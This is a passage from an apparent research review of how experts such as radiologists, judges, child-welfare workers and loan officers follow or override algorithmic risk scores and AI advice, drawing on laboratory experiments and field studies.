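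Other studies of wrong advice on mammograms give broadly similar figures. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, Pesapane and colleagues had six radiologists read 200 mammograms and found automation bias in 36.1% of the cases where they had deliberately made the AI give the wrong reading. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study in which experienced physicians failed to overrule incorrect advice in 33% to 48% of cases. The software has changed a great deal since then, but physicians apparently still have similar difficulty overruling it.

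Rosbach and colleagues report a lower figure for pathology, 7%, but it is the 38 harmful switches mentioned earlier as a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the advice was right. The 28 experts each assessed 20 images alone and then again with the AI two weeks later. A switch was harmful if it moved the estimate to the wrong side of 25% tumour cells, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. If the AI had been on the wrong side for, say, five of the 20 images, the same 38 switches would be 27% of the 140 assessments with wrong advice. Some of the 38 may also be ordinary inconsistency, since people don't always give the same estimate when they see an image twice.

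The estimates also show how far people move toward the AI's number, which a yes-or-no decision does not. On average, the final estimate gave a weight of 0.55 to the participant's first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. Leaving aside the constant in the equation, seeing an AI estimate of 40% would move an expert from 20% to about 29%, which is over the 25% line even though the expert rejected the AI's number.

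Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, meaning that people give too much weight to a number they have seen. But choosing a number midway between two independent estimates is sensible when they are about equally good, and the participants' average error fell with the AI. Participants still moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, though by less, which is better evidence that they gave it too much weight.

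### The same wrong grade under two labels

People might defer to any confident recommendation, whatever its source. To isolate the effect of the AI label, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a grade of 5 out of 10, which they randomly attributed to a colleague or to an AI. The grade was always wrong, as some teachers saw work that deserved 8 and others saw work that deserved 2. A list next to the work stated which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers could find the error by counting.

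When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave new grades that were on average 1.4 points away from the fair one. With the AI label, the gap was 1.6 points. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the gap by 22%; the unadjusted increase was about 14%. When the grade was too generous, the label made no clear difference.

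The label mattered less than teachers' general failure to correct the grade. Teachers left a large part of a three-point error in place even when the grade carried a colleague's name and the answers were already marked. The harsh grade is the more worrying case for a lender because it resembles a score that wrongly recommends declining an applicant.

Goulas and colleagues think harshness made the AI look competent, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the effect. They asked about the grader's ability only after the teachers had given their grades, and on average the teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI, even when the grade was harsh.

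### Why some studies find too much reliance and others too little

Studies disagree partly because of how researchers set up their tests. Suppose a physician working alone is right 80% of the time and, when the AI disagrees, sides with it half the time regardless of the case. On yes-or-no questions, the physician's accuracy with the AI will then be midway between 80% and the AI's own accuracy.

| How often the AI is right | Physician alone | Physician with AI | What an experimenter would report |
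|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 85% | Too little reliance, because always following the AI gives 90% |
| 50% | 80% | 65% | Too much reliance, because ignoring the AI gives 80% |
| 0% | 80% | 40% | Far too much reliance |

The physician behaves the same way in every row. An experiment can show only over-reliance if all the advice is wrong, and only under-reliance if all of it is right. The heartbeat trial found both in the same people because it varied the AI's accuracy.

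Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, while background information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading of the scan. If a radiologist reads a shadow on a scan as pneumonia and the AI's prediction also indicates pneumonia, that agreement is weaker evidence than a blood test that agrees, because the same shadow may have misled both the radiologist and the AI.

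People's trust in a system also depends on what they have seen of its performance. Participants in Dietvorst's experiments saw how the model's forecasts had turned out and became less willing to rely on it. The heartbeat participants were given a reassuring accuracy figure and had only their own hearing as evidence against it. Loan officers find out when approved borrowers default, but not whether the applicants they declined would have repaid. They might therefore become suspicious of passing scores and keep trusting failing ones, though none of these experiments tested that. Making an error visible also doesn't guarantee that people will reject the score, as the Greek teachers showed.

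People probably follow the advice more when a task is difficult, but this may depend on how difficult they think it is. The bankers believed they could read people and largely ignored an AI that would have earned them more. The AI label had a clear effect on humanities teachers, whose grading usually takes more judgment, but no clear effect on science and mathematics teachers. These subgroup estimates are imprecise.

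Expertise does not consistently make people less likely to follow AI advice. The least experienced radiologists were the most susceptible in the study by Pesapane and colleagues, and more experienced pathologists moved less towards the AI. But of the 11 studies on this question in the review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, four found that experts followed AI advice less often and seven found no clear relationship. An earlier mammography experiment, described in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, found that wrong advice could seriously impair radiologists at every level of expertise.

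People can also follow advice less often without getting better at choosing when to follow it. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, 22 endoscopists assessed videos of patients with a condition that can lead to cancer of the gullet. They disregarded correct AI advice and made a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases, while correct advice led them to change a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 8%. Non-experts were more likely than experts to make these corrections, while experts were more likely to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it.

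Time pressure had a modest effect in the pathology experiment. Participants moved 54% of the way to the AI's estimate on average when they had ten seconds per image, compared with 48% when they had no limit. They crossed the 25% line in the wrong direction 19 times in each condition. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier experiments had mixed results, with people in some of them relying on automation less when they had to hurry. People in a hurry may accept the advice without checking it, or they may not read it at all.

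### What the laboratory leaves out

None of these participants used a system for long. The heartbeat participants heard 40 recordings, the bankers compared 12 pairs of applicants, and the teachers in the labelling experiment regraded a single piece of work. A loan officer might see more scores than that in a week. If people check less over months as they get used to a reliable system, or over years as they lose the skill to work without it, experiments this short will miss most of the change.

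The participants also had little else to do. Schlicker and colleagues ran their trial in a quiet room, with good headphones and as many replays as people wanted. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists are usually short of time because cases pile up, and that a countdown on a screen may not have the same effect as a backlog. An officer with 60 files waiting can go through the easy ones quickly to leave more time for the hard ones, or can stop opening the files altogether, but a fixed time limit per image doesn't allow either.

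Blame is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. The bankers earned about five euros each, the teachers earned a 50-cent donation to charity, and nobody had to explain a default to a manager or a refusal to an applicant. Researchers have struggled to create a sense of responsibility even in a more realistic setting. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in a simulator and found that making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The pilots also tended to remember seeing confirming signals that had never appeared. If loan officers do the same, their notes are poor evidence of what they checked.

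Participants in these experiments also see many errors. The AI was wrong on 47% of the mammograms that the NHS readers saw, and the grade was wrong for every teacher. Researchers include so many because testing people on rare errors takes too long. If an AI made mistakes in only 2% of cases, each reader would need to examine 1,400 mammograms to meet 28 errors, which would take nearly ten hours at 25 seconds each. But frequent errors may make people suspicious. If so, reviewers who meet one error in 50 cases would catch a smaller share than the laboratory figures suggest. Participants may also look harder because they know that researchers are watching. A lender therefore can't use a figure such as 36% or 42% from these experiments to estimate the share of its own wrong scores that its officers miss.

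## Field studies in courts and public agencies

Judges, police officers and caseworkers use risk scores for years, with backlogs to clear and superiors who may ask why they let somebody go. Studies of their decisions therefore capture the habits and fear of blame that short experiments leave out. But researchers lose some control, because they seldom know which scores were wrong. They also can't measure a score's influence just by checking whether judges jail high-scoring defendants more often, since those defendants tend to have long criminal records and judges would jail them more often even without seeing the score.

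### How researchers isolate a score's influence

Researchers need cases that differ only in what the official saw, and a cutoff provides some. Suppose court software labels defendants high-risk from a score of 20 upwards. Defendants who score 19 and 20 have almost the same records, so if judges jail 40% of those at 19 and 52% of those at 20, the label probably explains most of the difference. In symbols,

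$$\text{effect of the label} = \lim_{s \downarrow c} E[D \mid s] - \lim_{s \uparrow c} E[D \mid s]$$

where D is 1 if the judge jails the defendant and 0 otherwise, s is the score and c is the cutoff. The two terms are the shares jailed just above and just below the cutoff. The estimate applies only to defendants near the line, and it goes wrong if clerks shade their answers to move people across it.

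A court can also show the score in randomly chosen cases and withhold it in the rest. The two groups of defendants will be alike on average, so any difference in the judges' decisions, beyond chance, comes from seeing the score. This comparison can measure the effect across the whole range of scores. But judges may apply what they learned from the scored cases to the others, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

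If a legislature makes a score compulsory from a certain date, researchers can compare decisions before and after that date. This is weaker evidence because police may have changed whom they arrest in the same year, or the law may also have told judges to release more people regardless of their scores.

Occasionally the software displays a wrong score by accident. If someone later works out the correct score, researchers can compare cases that had the same displayed score but different correct ones. This is the closest field method to a laboratory experiment that gives people wrong advice, though the affected cases may be unusual.

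These methods show whether a score changes decisions, but not whether officials are right to override it. Researchers can better assess overrides in courts that assign cases to judges at random, because they can compare strict and lenient judges who handled similar defendants.

### Kentucky and Virginia

In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that judges changed how they set bail, but that the share of defendants released rose only slightly. Even that change eroded over the next few years as judges went back to their old habits. Judges thus followed the score less over time, whereas we would expect them to follow it more if reliable software made them complacent.

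Judges also overrode the recommendations unequally. The reform recommended a default decision for each risk level, and Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, studied which defendants received harsher decisions than the default. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, summarise two reasons why the gap in jailing between Black and white defendants widened. Judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more often, so a white defendant with a low score was more likely to come before a judge who accepted it.

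Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied its effects in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. They found that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, according to Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* But judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and used the scores less over time.

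Leniency towards young defendants may not have been a mistake. Young people reoffend more, so a model that only predicts reoffending will score them high, but a judge may also think that a 19-year-old deserves less blame. Other departures from the score are harder to defend. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal justice, reports that judges in Virginia tended to give longer sentences than recommended when the defendant was Black.

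Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the score's recommendations against prison. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The simulation assumed that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. That assumption is too optimistic if judges imprisoned people for good reasons that the score didn't include.

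### Which judges override well

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared bail judges with the algorithm they were overriding. Their 2023 working paper reported that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most were no better than chance at choosing which recommendations to override.

Angelova and colleagues tried to find out how the other judges beat the algorithm. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the team collected further details from the case reports, such as homelessness, aggravating circumstances and the recommendation of a pretrial officer. The judges who beat the algorithm looked beyond the score to facts that mattered, and were much less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or who faced charges of violence against an adult. The judges who did worse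 also looked beyond the score, but they were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which predicted little about whether a defendant would misbehave. The study covered 62 judges, so these findings about what the better judges did are tentative.

### Two randomised trials of the same score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a pretrial score that dozens of US jurisdictions use. It combines the defendant's age with eight facts about criminal history to rate two risks on a scale from 1 to 6: missing a court date and committing a new crime. It also flags a risk of violence. Local rules then turn these ratings into a recommendation for the judge.

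*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports the first randomised trial of such a score, in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated the PSA for every defendant but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from lawyers about the defendant's job, family and record.

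*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,891 cases in which a judge decided bail with or without a printout of a risk score and recommendation. The judge required cash bail in about 25% of cases either way, but this average could stay the same even if the printout changed which people had to pay. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge did not see it and in 75.5% when the judge did. This increase of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0) means that seeing the printout removed slightly less than a fifth of the disagreements.

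Ben-Michael and colleagues found that those changes left the judge's overall rate of wrong decisions the same. They also found that following the PSA every time would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring bail from people who would have behaved well without it. Mostly ignoring the score was therefore reasonable here. However, as Grimon and Mills point out in *Better Together?* (2025), the result comes from a single judge.

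In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests from a larger trial in four Utah counties, where judges have less information. Utah judges make the first bail decision from documents, without a hearing. They see the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and any criminal history they choose to look up, plus the PSA if the defendant is in the group that gets it.

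These judges were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations. They demanded cash bail when the PSA recommended release, or would have, in 52.7% of all cases without the PSA and 46.1% with it. Judges who saw a recommendation to release a defendant without bail still rejected it about 72% of the time. Counting both kinds of recommendation, agreement rose from about 42% without the PSA to about 48% with it.

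Whether this was an improvement depends on how much bail harms the people who have to pay it. Imai and colleagues compared decisions made with and without the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) under many assumptions about the harm of bail and of new crimes. The more harm they attributed to bail, the more often the decisions made with the PSA were better.

### Do judges rely on scores too much?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects in court, and that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance. The two trials fit the first claim well, but some older evidence suggests a larger effect. The review cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which scores cut the odds of incarceration by 37%. If courts would otherwise have jailed half of all defendants, that would reduce the share jailed to 39%. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk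 of bias, so the trials deserve more weight.

A small average effect doesn't rule out over-reliance, because it doesn't show what judges do when the score is wrong. If seeing a score changed six decisions in 100, and in all six the judge had been right and the score wrong, the effect would be small but entirely harmful. That is unlikely in Dane County, where the error rate didn't change, so helpful and harmful changes must have roughly cancelled out. Few court studies can directly check how judges respond to wrong scores.

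In the one court study where the advice had known errors, Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) examined Maryland sentencing recommendations that officials had miscalculated. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly too low for violent offences, but discounted those that were mistakenly too high. These recommendations came from people applying guidelines rather than from a predictive model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite the study as evidence that judges anchor on numbers, but they do not count it when they assess over-reliance.

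The review also states that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time. In Ben-Michael and colleagues' figures, the judge agreed with the recommendation 70% of the time without having seen it. The error makes little difference to the review's conclusion, but it shows how easy it is to mistake agreement for compliance.

A judge who disregards the score may still be deferring to someone else. The review describes a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail, but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a rule that used only two factors best described the decisions of three quarters of the participants. Low reliance on software is therefore poor evidence of independent judgment. The court studies show that US judges readily reject scores, but not that they identify the inaccurate ones.

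### Child-welfare workers with faulty scores

An accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed a better test. Workers there answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each family from 1 to 20, using records of earlier contact with child welfare, the courts and other services. For families it rated at highest risk of having a child removed, the software displayed an instruction to investigate, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

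A software fault sometimes caused the tool to treat a family's history as zero when it was not. Most displayed scores were still correct or close, but some were far too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had done on about 11,800 calls before and after the tool was introduced.

Workers caught many of the scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those who should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Families whose correct score would have triggered the instruction to investigate were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score appeared, even if it was more than 12 points too low. The workers seem to have chosen well, since investigators opened cases for more than half of the families they visited in the 11 to 15 range whose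 scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Workers responded differently to scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the families whom the tool wrongly marked for mandatory investigation, compared with 66% of all the families it marked. The lower rate suggests they noticed some of the errors, but they still investigated most of the wrongly marked families. Lower on the scale, workers showed little sign of correcting scores that were too high. They may have thought an unnecessary visit was a safer mistake than missing a child in danger, and investigating a marked family also spared them a conversation with their supervisor.

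It is unclear how much the displayed score influenced workers. After the tool was introduced, they investigated 71% of the families who should have had the mark, up from 58% before. The rate was about the same for families whose displayed score was far too low, so the score may not explain the increase. Perhaps the launch made workers read the records more carefully. Large errors were uncommon, so the rates for badly underscored families are rough estimates.

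The conditions favoured the workers. They had heard the call, which the tool had not used, and could look up the correct history in the county's database. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who join later would do as well. If the records had been wrong, the workers would have had much less evidence against the score.

Overrides also reduced racial disparities in Allegheny, the reverse of what happened in Kentucky. Lee and colleagues cite an analysis in which the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates was 9%, compared with the 20% the tool alone would have produced. Using updated data from the county, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* that the main results held. So a rule that made overriding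 harder would probably have narrowed the racial gap in Kentucky and widened it in Allegheny.

### A score that helped without being followed

Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county, covering 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers heard each report read aloud and looked up the family's score, which the tool displayed for only about half of families, chosen at random. They then discussed the case until they agreed on whether to investigate. The teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

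The teams did not follow the tool's scores. They investigated high-scoring and low-scoring families at roughly the same rate, with or without the tool, and the total number of investigations stayed the same. However, children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. That difference alone could be due to chance (p = 0.068), but an index of six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect also fell (p = 0.046).

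Grimon and Mills suggest that the score changed what the teams talked about. It summarised the family's history, which workers would otherwise have had to look up, so they had more time to discuss whether the new allegation pointed to a change for the worse. Teams with the score wrote more in their meeting notes about family structure and changes in circumstances, which fits this account. A family with a high score might also have had a visit only months before, so another would achieve little.

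In this trial, the tool influenced which low-scoring and which high-scoring families the teams chose. An auditor who checked only how often the teams agreed with the score would have concluded that the tool had no influence.

### Admissions officers and an arbitrary score

Lee and colleagues tested whether experts follow arbitrary differences in scores. Two models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about a particular person, so that person's score may depend on which model an institution happened to buy. At a selective US university, the researchers trained two models to predict who would be admitted, one on a single year's applicants and the other on two years'. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomly chose which model's score, from 1 to 10, the admissions officers saw.

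The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants. Showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the true effect could well be zero. The effect also did not grow steadily as the gap between the two scores widened.

This result shows that officers don't simply admit whoever scores well, but the score could still have a moderate influence. Officers admitted about 4% of the applicants in question when they saw the lower score. The data are compatible with the higher score raising that rate by up to about one percentage point, or a quarter more admissions. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether officers ignored the score or used it while allowing for some error.

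The university made the score easy to discount by presenting it as a rough guide to which files to read first and setting no cutoff. Its officers also had recommendation letters that the models had not used. By contrast, a loan officer who opens a file marked "decline" sees a recommended decision before reviewing the application.

### Offices where staff almost never override

Some public agencies report far higher acceptance of risk scores. In Spain, a police officer who takes a domestic violence complaint fills in a questionnaire, and a system called VioGén uses the answers to assign the victim a risk level that determines how much protection she gets. Satariano and Toll Pifarré (2024), in the *New York Times* article *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her*, reported that officers accept the level about 95% of the time. Officers can raise the level but not lower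 it.

Catalonia's prisons use a score called RisCanvi to help make decisions such as whether to grant parole. AlgorithmWatch (2021), in *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, reported that staff disagree with the score 3.2% of the time. Starting in 2014, Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Niklas (2019), in *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system*, reported that clerks questioned fewer than one in 100 of the software's decisions.

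| Officials | Agreement when they did not see the score | Agreement when they saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge in Dane County | 70% | 76% |
| Judges in Utah | 42% | 48% |
| Spanish police (VioGén) | Not known | 95% |
| Catalan prison staff (RisCanvi) | Not known | 97% |
| Polish job-centre clerks | Not known | Over 99% |

Professional standing probably explains part of the difference between judges and clerks. Judges are independent by law, and under Wisconsin's statute the judge was to consider matters such as ties to the community, which the PSA leaves out. Job-centre clerks answer to managers, and Niklas attributed their behaviour to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the process was objective.

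Having to justify an override discourages people but doesn't always stop them. Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop a family marked for mandatory investigation, and they still dropped a third of those families. They could give the supervisor a reason based on the call they had heard. A Spanish police officer has met the victim but has already entered much of what she said into the questionnaire, so the officer may have little left to cite against the result.

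Access to other information can't be the whole explanation either. Utah's judges had only a thin paper file, yet they rejected most recommendations to release. They seem to have disagreed with the policy behind the score, which accepted more risk than they would. The effect of time per case is hard to isolate, because the Colorado teams had colleagues to consult as well as time for discussion. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

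### What a 95% acceptance rate can mean

The table's empty cells matter more than its highest figures, because a high acceptance rate doesn't show how many decisions the software changed. Suppose officers at two police stations each handle 1,000 complaints and accept the software's risk level in 950. Without seeing that level, officers would have chosen the same one in 930 cases at the first station and 700 at the second. The software therefore changed about 20 decisions at the first station and 250 at the second, although the acceptance rate is the same.

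Agreement is also likely to be high when most cases get the same rating. If the software rates 90% of people as low-risk, and an officer who can't see its ratings does the same, they will agree on about 82% of cases even if each picks the other 10% at random.

Staff may also exercise their judgment before the score appears. An officer who thinks a woman is in danger can answer a doubtful question in the way that raises her risk level, and then accept the result. The officer would count as compliant in an acceptance rate. Lee and colleagues cite fieldwork by Brayne and Christin in a police department and a criminal court, where algorithmic tools tended to move discretion into less visible parts of the work rather than remove it.

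The 95% agreement rate is still not reassuring. On yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally common, a person and a model that make unrelated mistakes would each have to be right about 97% of the time to agree that often. Risk scores in criminal justice are far less accurate. In a review of six pretrial tools cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the tools rated a defendant who went on to offend or miss court as riskier than one who did not between 64% and 73% of the time. If the European systems are about as accurate, staff who judged each case for themselves should disagree with the scores fairly often, unless the staff and the systems were making the same mistakes.

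When staff accept more than 95% of scores, there is good reason to suspect deference, particularly where a wrong score can cost people their income, as it did in the Dutch and Michigan benefit scandals. To confirm this, an agency has to find out what its staff would have decided without the score. Dane County did so by withholding the printed score from the judge in odd-numbered cases.

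## Field studies in lending and insurance underwriting

Lenders can measure a reviewer's decisions in money because each approved loan eventually makes or loses a known sum, whereas nobody agrees on how to measure the harm of wrongly jailing a defendant. Unlike judges and caseworkers, many loan officers also earn a bonus on the loans they make, so they may want an applicant to pass for reasons unrelated to the applicant.

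### Which applications reach an officer

Most lenders that use scores approve strong applicants and decline weak ones automatically, and refer those in between to loan officers. Some use two scores, so an applicant might pass on the credit bureau's score but fail on the bank's own. The FDIC calls such combinations a grey area in its manual, and tells banks to track the losses on each combination so that they can adjust the cutoffs. A bank that does this will gradually replace some of its officers' decisions with a more detailed rule.

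An officer who overrides a score normally has to choose a reason code from a list, such as "income verified by other means" or "long-standing customer". The bank can then compare how loans with each code turned out and check that overrides stay within the limits supervisors expect. However, the codes are reliable only if officers choose them honestly, and an officer who simply liked the applicant can still choose "long-standing customer".

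Referring difficult cases to people may give them the cases they handle worst. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment at a top-ten auto lender, in which algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriting and had 6.8% lower default rates. People and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on riskier and more complex loans, while the algorithm's results stayed fairly stable. The experiment compared people with the algorithm, so it doesn't show how well people would have reviewed the algorithm's recommendations.

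### Suppliers with a slider

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested what happens when lenders get more freedom to depart from a model's recommendations. The 428 lenders were companies that sold goods to other businesses on credit. All subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit line. (Costello sat on its advisory board.) At the end of November 2018, Credit2B gave about half of the lenders, chosen at random, a slider that moved the recommended line up or down, and told them to use it if they had private information about a customer.

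The other lenders could also depart from the recommendation, and often did. Before the trial, the credit lenders gave differed from the recommended line by about 51% on average. The slider raised that difference by about 18 percentage points, so the experiment compares lenders who had more discretion with lenders who had less.

Lenders with the slider did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts to offset fewer, larger increases, and moved credit towards customers with lower scores. Even so, late payments fell 13% more in their portfolios than in other lenders' portfolios over the next two months. Their customers' scores at Experian, a separate credit agency, also improved by two or three points more.

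Nearly all of the improvement came from private companies that published no accounts and had no social media presence. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private companies that used social media. A supplier that visits a small workshop every week may know a good deal about it, even when the model has very little data on it.

Discretion made payment worse among customers that several suppliers were competing for. This may have been deliberate, since a supplier might reasonably accept some late payment in return for a sale. The same decision would be a mistake by the standard of a model trained only to predict late payment. Total orders rose 68% more for lenders with the slider, but that result needs confirming because it relied partly on customers' own projections and is very large for a two-month trial.

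Some of these companies required staff to follow the recommendation in the credit report, but moving the slider changed that recommendation, and Credit2B did not save the movements. An employee could therefore raise a customer's recommended credit line, lend that amount, and appear to have followed the model exactly.

### Officers who change the inputs

Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 consumer loan applications from 2008 to 2010 at a large European bank that had banned loan officers from overriding its rating system. The system rated applicants from 1 (best) to 24 and rejected everyone whose rating was worse than the cutoff. But officers entered the applicant's income, costs, assets and debts themselves, and they could change the entries and request a new rating as often as they liked.

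Loan officers had an incentive to do this because their bonus could reach 25% of salary and depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid. The bank also ranked officers against each other at least weekly. Berg and colleagues give the example of a €4,000 loan from May 2009, when applicants needed a rating of 11 or better.

| Attempt | Monthly income entered | Debts entered | Rating | Result |
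|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1,900 | €23,000 | 12 | Rejected |
| 2 | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Passed |
| 3 | €1,950 | €19,000 | Worse than 11 | Failed |
| 4 | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Loan made |

The officer had corrected the debts to €19,000 and then put the lower figure back, so this was hardly a typing error.

One such file proves little, but in January 2009 the bank changed its cutoff from 14 to 11 without changing its officers' sales targets, and the jump in attempts moved with the cutoff. Before the change, officers made an average of 2.1 attempts for applicants first rated 14, which just passed, and 3.2 for those first rated 15, which just failed. Afterwards, they made an average of 1.9 attempts for applicants first rated 11 and 2.8 for those first rated 12.

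Among loans that finished exactly at the cutoff, those that took more attempts defaulted more often, which would not be expected if officers were only correcting honest mistakes. Before 2009, 12.2% of these loans with three or more attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.1% of those with one or two. After the change, the figures were 10.1% and 7.8%. Berg and colleagues found no significant difference at better ratings, where officers had no need to raise an applicant's rating to reach the cutoff.

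Two further findings suggest manipulation. Default rates were higher when officers made their attempts in quick succession and when they had reduced the applicant's reported debts or costs. An officer could reduce reported debts by leaving one out, but needed a document to support a higher income.

The officers' changes influenced these decisions but added no useful information about the borrowers. Berg and colleagues found that the first rating was informative about default, but the improvement after officers changed entries was not. Suppose our courier's bank bans overrides, and an officer who is convinced that the courier will repay changes "time in current work" from one year to three, which raises the score from 612 to 624. If officers did this mainly for applicants they had good reason to trust, the improved ratings should have predicted repayment better than the original ones.

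None of this would have appeared in an ordinary report on overrides, because the bank's official systems kept only the final attempt. Every loan therefore had a passing rating, and the override rate was zero. Berg and colleagues could see the earlier attempts because one risk-management system had archived them, which officers generally didn't know. The Spanish police's 95% acceptance rate could hide similar changes.

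In the published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) estimated that these incentives cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Manipulation was widespread, and officers with poor sales did more of it towards the end of the year. Berg and colleagues conclude that a bank must either remove the skewed incentives or reliably detect false entries. Saving every scoring attempt would be an inexpensive first step. If a bank only bans overrides, its staff may influence lending decisions as much as before, while the bank knows much less about it.

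### Overruling an AI-written report

Officers at a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, have far more freedom. The company relied entirely on an AI model from 2021 to mid-2023, but a cap on interest rates meant it could no longer charge risky borrowers enough, and the model turned down too many applicants, so the company hired loan officers to make the final decisions. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied about 18,500 of the loans these officers approved in 2024 in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*.

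The AI uses over 20,000 variables to write a due-diligence report on each applicant, which recommends approval or denial, an amount, an interest rate and a term. An officer reads the report, meets online with the applicant and the salesperson for about 30 minutes, and decides. The AI had recommended denial for 61% of the loans that officers approved. Officers also lent more than the AI recommended, for longer terms and at lower rates.

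These officers did not defer to the AI, but their independence brought little overall benefit. Chen and colleagues estimated the profit on each loan under the officer's terms and under the AI's. The officer's terms did better in 52% of cases, but on average they did worse by about 0.5% of the amount lent, because a few loans lost a great deal.

That comparison leaves out the most important question about the 61%, which is whether making the loans was better than refusing them. The AI attached an amount, rate and term to each application even when it recommended denial, and the main estimate compares the officer's terms with those. A second calculation led to the same conclusions about when officers help, but it assumes that the company would otherwise have lent the money to other customers at its average interest rate. The study also covers only approved loans, so it can't show whether officers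 were right to refuse anyone.

The study found that officers added more profit when their comments mentioned facts such as a customer's standing with suppliers or a son willing to help with the interest. They added less when they had a personal connection to the borrower or the salesperson, when they had fallen behind their colleagues in approvals, and late on Fridays, when weekly targets were due. They also did worse with complex applications and unfamiliar industries, and slightly worse in the half hour before dinner. Complexity and tiredness together explained more of the variation than conflicts of interest or the use of extra facts.

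In July 2024, the company began explicitly counting defaults when it evaluated officers. After that, most conflicts of interest did less damage and the extra facts helped more, but complexity and tiredness did more damage, perhaps because officers were trying harder and had more to think about. Better incentives seem to improve officers' motives without increasing the number of cases they can judge well in a day.

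In a field experiment on what makes an override useful, Wang, Zhang and Lu (*The Power of Disagreement*, 2025) showed some loan evaluators, but not others, the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. Lu said in an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that evaluators who saw the factors didn't disagree much more often, but chose better when to disagree. They did best when they overrode recommendations whose listed factors seemed to contradict one another. This reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing bad loans.

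Lu said that following the algorithm was sensible in most cases and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. ASU News goes further than he did by introducing the experiment as an argument for scepticism about AI.

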